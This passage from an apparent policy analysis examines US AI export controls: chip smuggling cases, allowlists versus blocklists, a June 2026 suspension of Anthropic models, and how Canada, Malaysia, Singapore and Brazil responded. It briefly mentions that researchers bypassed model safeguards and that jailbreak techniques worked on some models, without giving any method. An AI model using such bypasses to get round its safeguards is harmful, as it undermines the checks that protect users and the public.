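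By late October, a wave of disclosures of serious security flaws had become known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, interprets the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to repair the internet. The strain could equally mean that the listed organizations' head start was too short. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many of the flaws those organizations had already fixed in their own systems.

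### Would a blocklist have done as well?

The Supermicro case is the best evidence that a blocklist would not have been enough for chips. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used the servers it ordered. Under a blocklist, nobody had a reason to check this until officials became suspicious. A reviewer handling a license application would have faced the question before the first delivery, and a visit to the company's premises might have answered it.

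Smaller smugglers would have had an easier time. The roughly 1,600 H100s in the ALX case are fewer than the 1,699 that the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a license. The buyer would have had to file a false certificate, but people who already falsify customs forms would probably have been willing to do that. The two largest cases account for most of the alleged volume, so an allowlist with this exception could still have caught most of it if the reviewers were good. A large approved data center could also have become a smuggling route. BIS has hardly used the program for approving data centers, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

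A better blocklist might have caught some of the same companies. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, but by then Megaspeed had been importing chips for about two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have acted sooner with more inspectors and better sales data, without requiring a license from every honest buyer in Malaysia. Bureaucracy Times criticized the November rule on this point, and BIS did not compare the two approaches in the part of the rule that explains its purpose.

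For models, a blocklist is a poor alternative because a criminal may be able to get around it by opening one new account. A more realistic alternative is to add safeguards and sell the model to everyone, as Anthropic has done with Fable 5 since July. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards. Safeguards can also fail, and Amazon's researchers had found a way past an earlier version, but they let a rural hospital use the model without first getting on a list. Once an equally capable open model is available, attackers can use that instead, so excluding the hospital no longer keeps the capability from them.

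## Costs for companies and allies

Companies and foreign governments have predicted large costs from the Commerce Department's allowlists, but few have put figures on losses they have suffered. BIS never enforced the country tiers that industry opposed most. The June 2026 orders cut off customers' access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and the November chip rule is less than a month old.

### Industry and the 2025 tiers

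In January 2025 Nvidia said the Diffusion Rule would do nothing for US security and would weaken American competitiveness. It complained that the rule covered technology already found in gaming PCs. This complaint was only partly fair. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that BIS also widened an exception that let sellers ship chips not meant for data centers to most of the world without a license.

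The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents makers of chip-making equipment, complained in a letter to President Biden (Virtualization Review, 2025). The cloud company Oracle raised the most detailed objections. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, its executive vice president, Glueck (2025), claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. He cited a newspaper article but showed no calculation.

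The figure is far too high for AI chips. By the estimate of Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The rule did not restrict sales inside the United States, and China already needed licenses. That leaves:

100 − 72 − 10 = 18 percent

Some of the 18 percent went to exempt partners such as Japan and Germany. Foreign demand could have grown faster than American demand, but hardly enough to get near 80 percent.

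Glueck made a stronger argument about the cost of becoming an approved data center. BIS chose the FedRAMP High security standard, which requires yearly outside audits and special staffing and access controls. The US government designed the standard for its own sensitive data, and Glueck wrote that thousands of commercial data centers abroad had no reason to meet it. Perkins Coie adds that a company with worldwide approval had to notify BIS 180 days before chips could go to a new site.

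Letting companies put no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one non-partner country would also have favored the biggest companies. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could have put only 7,000 in Malaysia, even if it had promised customers there more, while a company with a million could have put 70,000 there.

Some of Glueck's other objections do not apply to the published rule, perhaps because he was writing about a draft. He called the small-order exception "almost meaningless" because he thought all sellers to a country shared one cap. The published exception allowed each buyer up to 1,699 H100s a year. That is plenty for a bank adapting a model to its own records, but not for a company renting computing power to a whole country.

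Glueck also dismissed fears of diversion as "unfounded", arguing that nobody can hide a data center big enough to train a frontier model. The allegations against Megaspeed have made that harder to accept, although he was talking about American cloud companies and Megaspeed is not one.

The industry was divided over the rule. Anthropic supported it in a 2025 submission, arguing that it would keep powerful AI infrastructure from China and let the United States set standards. Nvidia, Oracle and Anthropic were not neutral forecasters. Nvidia and Oracle stood to lose foreign sales, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with foreign developers who would have had less of it under the rule.

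### What the June shutdown cost customers

The news site The State of AI reports that Mythos and Fable disappeared overnight from corporate systems in finance, health care and infrastructure, but it gives no figure for the losses.

The costs were probably smaller than the reaction suggests, because Anthropic had released both models only three days earlier and its older models kept running. A customer that used Claude Opus 4.8 on Monday could go back to it on Saturday.

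Still, some companies had come to depend on a three-day-old model without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points to software that automatically adopts the newest model. A hospital's tool for summarizing patient records might have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and stopped working on Friday night. Switching back may take an engineer a few minutes, but the hospital may also have to retest the tool or check its contracts before using it for patients.

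For customers who used Mythos 5 to look for security flaws, Opus 4.8 was a weaker substitute. Flaws they might have found in those two weeks stayed open longer, though nobody has published a count of them.

### Checking users' nationality

If Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans, its customers would have had to do much of the work of identifying foreign users.

An American bank with offices in New York and London, for example, would first have to find every program that sends requests to the restricted model, including tools run by suppliers and AI agents that run unattended. It would then have to determine which employees and contractors can reach those programs, and each person's legal status. Greenberg Traurig warns that indirect use matters too, such as when company software passes a foreign employee's request to the model without notifying anyone.

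Even a low error rate in identity checks could give many people unlicensed access to a mass-market model. If 100 million foreigners tried to use a model and the check wrongly cleared 1 percent of them, a million people would get access without a license (both numbers are illustrative). The developer could face penalties for each release, which gives it good reason to block everyone, including Americans.

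### What a place on the list is worth

Organizations named in Annex A avoided most of this work because their foreign employees were exempt. A listed bank could give Mythos 5 to its whole security team, while an unlisted competitor could not get the model and would have had to rely on weaker models or hire a listed firm.

Being left off the list hurts small security companies and university researchers more than it hurts most banks, because their work is finding flaws. They can use Fable 5, but its classifiers block many requests about hacking, including legitimate ones. Unlisted researchers also cannot check a developer's claims about the restricted model. This affects public policy as well as their careers, because the dispute over the Amazon bypass depended on technical claims that few outsiders could test.

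American-owned companies have a similar advantage with chips, because of their exemption in the five countries the November rule singles out, which Morrison Foerster describes. Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center waits three months for a license to buy 2,000 H100s that it could rent out at $2 an hour each (an assumed price, with every chip in use):

2,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days = $8.64 million

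A Malaysian company waiting for chips might not have to pay for them until they arrive, but it still has to pay for its building, power contract and staff. Meanwhile, a nearby American-owned competitor could earn the revenue the Malaysian company is missing, and the Malaysian company may lose its customer for good.

These reasons give grounds to expect an advantage, but do not show that one exists. Annex A was a legal exemption for only four days, too short to shift market shares, and BIS has had only a few weeks to decide on licenses under the new rule.

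### Allies outside the top tier

The Diffusion Rule left 17 of the European Union's 27 members outside the top tier. Fortune (2025) also listed Mexico, Switzerland and Israel among the close partners that faced restrictions. Glueck noted that neither of the two US threat assessments cited in the draft had named Portugal as a country of concern.

The split between member states was awkward for the EU's single market. Without approved data center status, a German company would have needed a license to move 5,000 H100s from Munich to its own site in Poland. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern on the day of the announcement and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

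BIS later partly accepted this complaint, saying the rule had offended partners by treating them as second-tier. The excluded countries never had to live under the caps, so the main harm was to their confidence in the United States. Repeal cannot undo that harm, because they have learned that Washington was willing to ration computing power among its friends.

### Canada and Europe after the shutdown

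Canada had been in the top tier for chips, but Lutnick's June 2026 letter treated Canadians like all other foreigners. Two days later, shortly before the G7 summit, Prime Minister Mark Carney discussed the shutdown while in Ireland (Fortune, 2026). "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), adding that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify".

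Carney, a former central banker, also compared the episode to the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The comparison works in one respect, because institutions that rely on the same few models can all lose access to them at once.

The shutdown gave Carney a vivid argument for Canada's existing policy but did not change that policy. He had launched "AI for All", a $2.3 billion strategy, on 4 June, eight days before the letter. The strategy already treated reliance on foreign cloud companies as a weakness and included a national supercomputer and computing infrastructure under Canadian control.

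Policymakers in Europe also cited the restrictions as proof that they needed their own AI, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. It quotes Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Toronto AI company Cohere, calling the US move a "massive wake-up call". Gomez had a commercial interest in saying this, because Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own hardware. But a bank that runs such a model itself is better protected against a sudden order from Washington, even if the model is less capable.

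### Which foreign bodies can use restricted models

Neither the US government nor the developers have published a full list of foreign bodies with access, or the terms those bodies accept. In August it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not respond.

The individual cases that are public suggest that access depends on an arrangement with a developer, which US officials can interrupt.

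| Foreign body | What is known about its access |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Fable 5 before release, lost access in the June shutdown, and had tested Mythos 5 by December |
| Samsung Electronics | Reportedly joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing on 2 June and lost Mythos 5 ten days later. Whether it got the model back is unconfirmed |
| SK Telecom | Had access to Mythos until Anthropic cut it off at the White House's request |
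| EU institutions | No access to a restricted model confirmed |

The British institute's loss of access hurt the United States too, because the institute's testers had been looking for the kind of bypass that worried Lutnick. BIS could have avoided this at little risk by writing a standing exemption for allied government testers into the June letter.

Fable 5 has been on general sale again since 1 July, so allied governments can use the underlying model with safeguards. But they lack assured access to versions without those safeguards, which their cyber defenders would want.

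### Southeast Asia's response to the November rule

Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", but he planned to ask Washington how licensing would work and what services data centers could offer to others. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported similar calls for guidance and support for companies.

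The $100 billion does not measure the damage, because it includes money already spent and because the rule exempts American-owned buyers such as Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia.

By 6 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had said tens of thousands of workers could be affected and had sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the impact, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He also wanted Southeast Asian countries to take a common position.

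Anwar was warning about jobs that could be lost, and his number seems to combine two industries. The new license requirement most directly affects data centers, which employ few people once they are running. BIS kept its exception for companies that handle controlled chips while manufacturing them, which should protect many factory jobs. Small Malaysian chip designers are more exposed because they can no longer rely on transistor counts.

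Anwar and BIS may be describing different restrictions. According to The Straits Times, Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Washington wanted chips made in Malaysia by American companies to be exported only to the United States. The November rule controls advanced chips sent to Malaysia and has no such general condition. Anwar may have been referring to a separate trade agreement.

Singapore has tried to win back American trust. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help US officials check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Digital minister Josephine Teo asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Singapore is in effect asking for an allowlist of its own companies, which BIS could provide through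 its existing approved data center scheme.

### Brazil's response

Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact of the US rule restricting chip sales to Brazil, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, expected the rule to affect the federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer and private data centers that benefit from the government's Redata incentives. He stressed that a license requirement is not an embargo.

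BIS did not explain its treatment of Brazil, but Brazilian commentators have offered an explanation. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives a project at the port of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará, as the most likely reason. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also points to a data center in Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and argues that the rule targets computing power Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

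A data center anywhere already needs a license to supply that much computing power to a Chinese company, but the requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, and TikTok's main business is recommending videos. Listing Brazil lets BIS review chips for a Brazilian-owned data center even if ByteDance uses them only for recommendations. The theory is therefore plausible, though BIS has not confirmed it. If it is right, a Brazilian university that wants eight H100s needs a license because of one Chinese company's project.

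### Are buyers turning to China?

Opponents of nearly every measure have predicted that it would help China. Glueck (2024) said in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the Diffusion Rule guaranteed the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI deployments to China, and made a similar forecast about the Remote Access Security Act in *How we win* (June 2026). Stratfor (2026) warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* that limits on model releases could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the November rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom.

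None of these forecasts includes an example of an American company losing a contract because of an allowlist. The Commerce Department never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so Glueck's first prediction was never tested.

One possible contract was in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced a deployment of 3,000 Huawei AI chips in May 2025, a week after BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. If the chips were Ascend 910Cs, they would have matched about 1,800 H100s, less than 4 percent of the cap the rule had set for Malaysia.

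Critics also cite drones as a precedent. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Chinese drones arguably flooded the world market after Washington limited exports of American ones. The comparison with chips is weak so far, because Huawei's chips, which are slower than American ones, are scarce even in China, so few are left to export to countries like Malaysia or Brazil.

The comparison is stronger for models because Chinese developers publish capable ones that anyone can download, and no foreign supplier can switch off a copy that a company runs itself. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published weights could have made these models more appealing, as CSIS warned. But the rule controlled only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and few developers in middle-group countries were near that level.

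Customers also choose Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so growing use of them would not by itself prove the critics right. A jump in use after 12 June 2026, especially among foreign companies that had used Fable 5, would be better evidence. The easiest substitute for those companies was another American model, such as Opus 4.8.

So far, governments do not appear to be turning toward China. Canada is spending on its own computing infrastructure, Singapore has offered to help with inspections, and Malaysia is still negotiating. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. That suggests American suppliers still have a strong position, but also that a good alternative would find buyers.

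### What allies get in return

Officials argue that allies benefit because controls make it safe to share the technology. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised a "trusted technology ecosystem" that took account of allies' wish to share in the benefits, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'* reported that the White House wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails". The Trump administration abandoned the tiers but kept part of the argument. In announcing the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the United States was committed to promoting American technology worldwide for "legitimate commercial purposes".

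The defense is fairly strong for chips. Most countries now face no general license requirement, and buyers in the five listed countries can still apply for a license. Allies also have their own reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese and Russian militaries. They can benefit from models without being on any list, because when an American company uses a model to find and fix a flaw in Firefox, users in Warsaw and São Paulo get the fix too.

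Allies need a supply that is both safe from theft and reliable, and the first does not guarantee the second. BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix 120 days' notice when it withdrew the approvals of their factories in China, but foreign users of Fable 5 got no notice.
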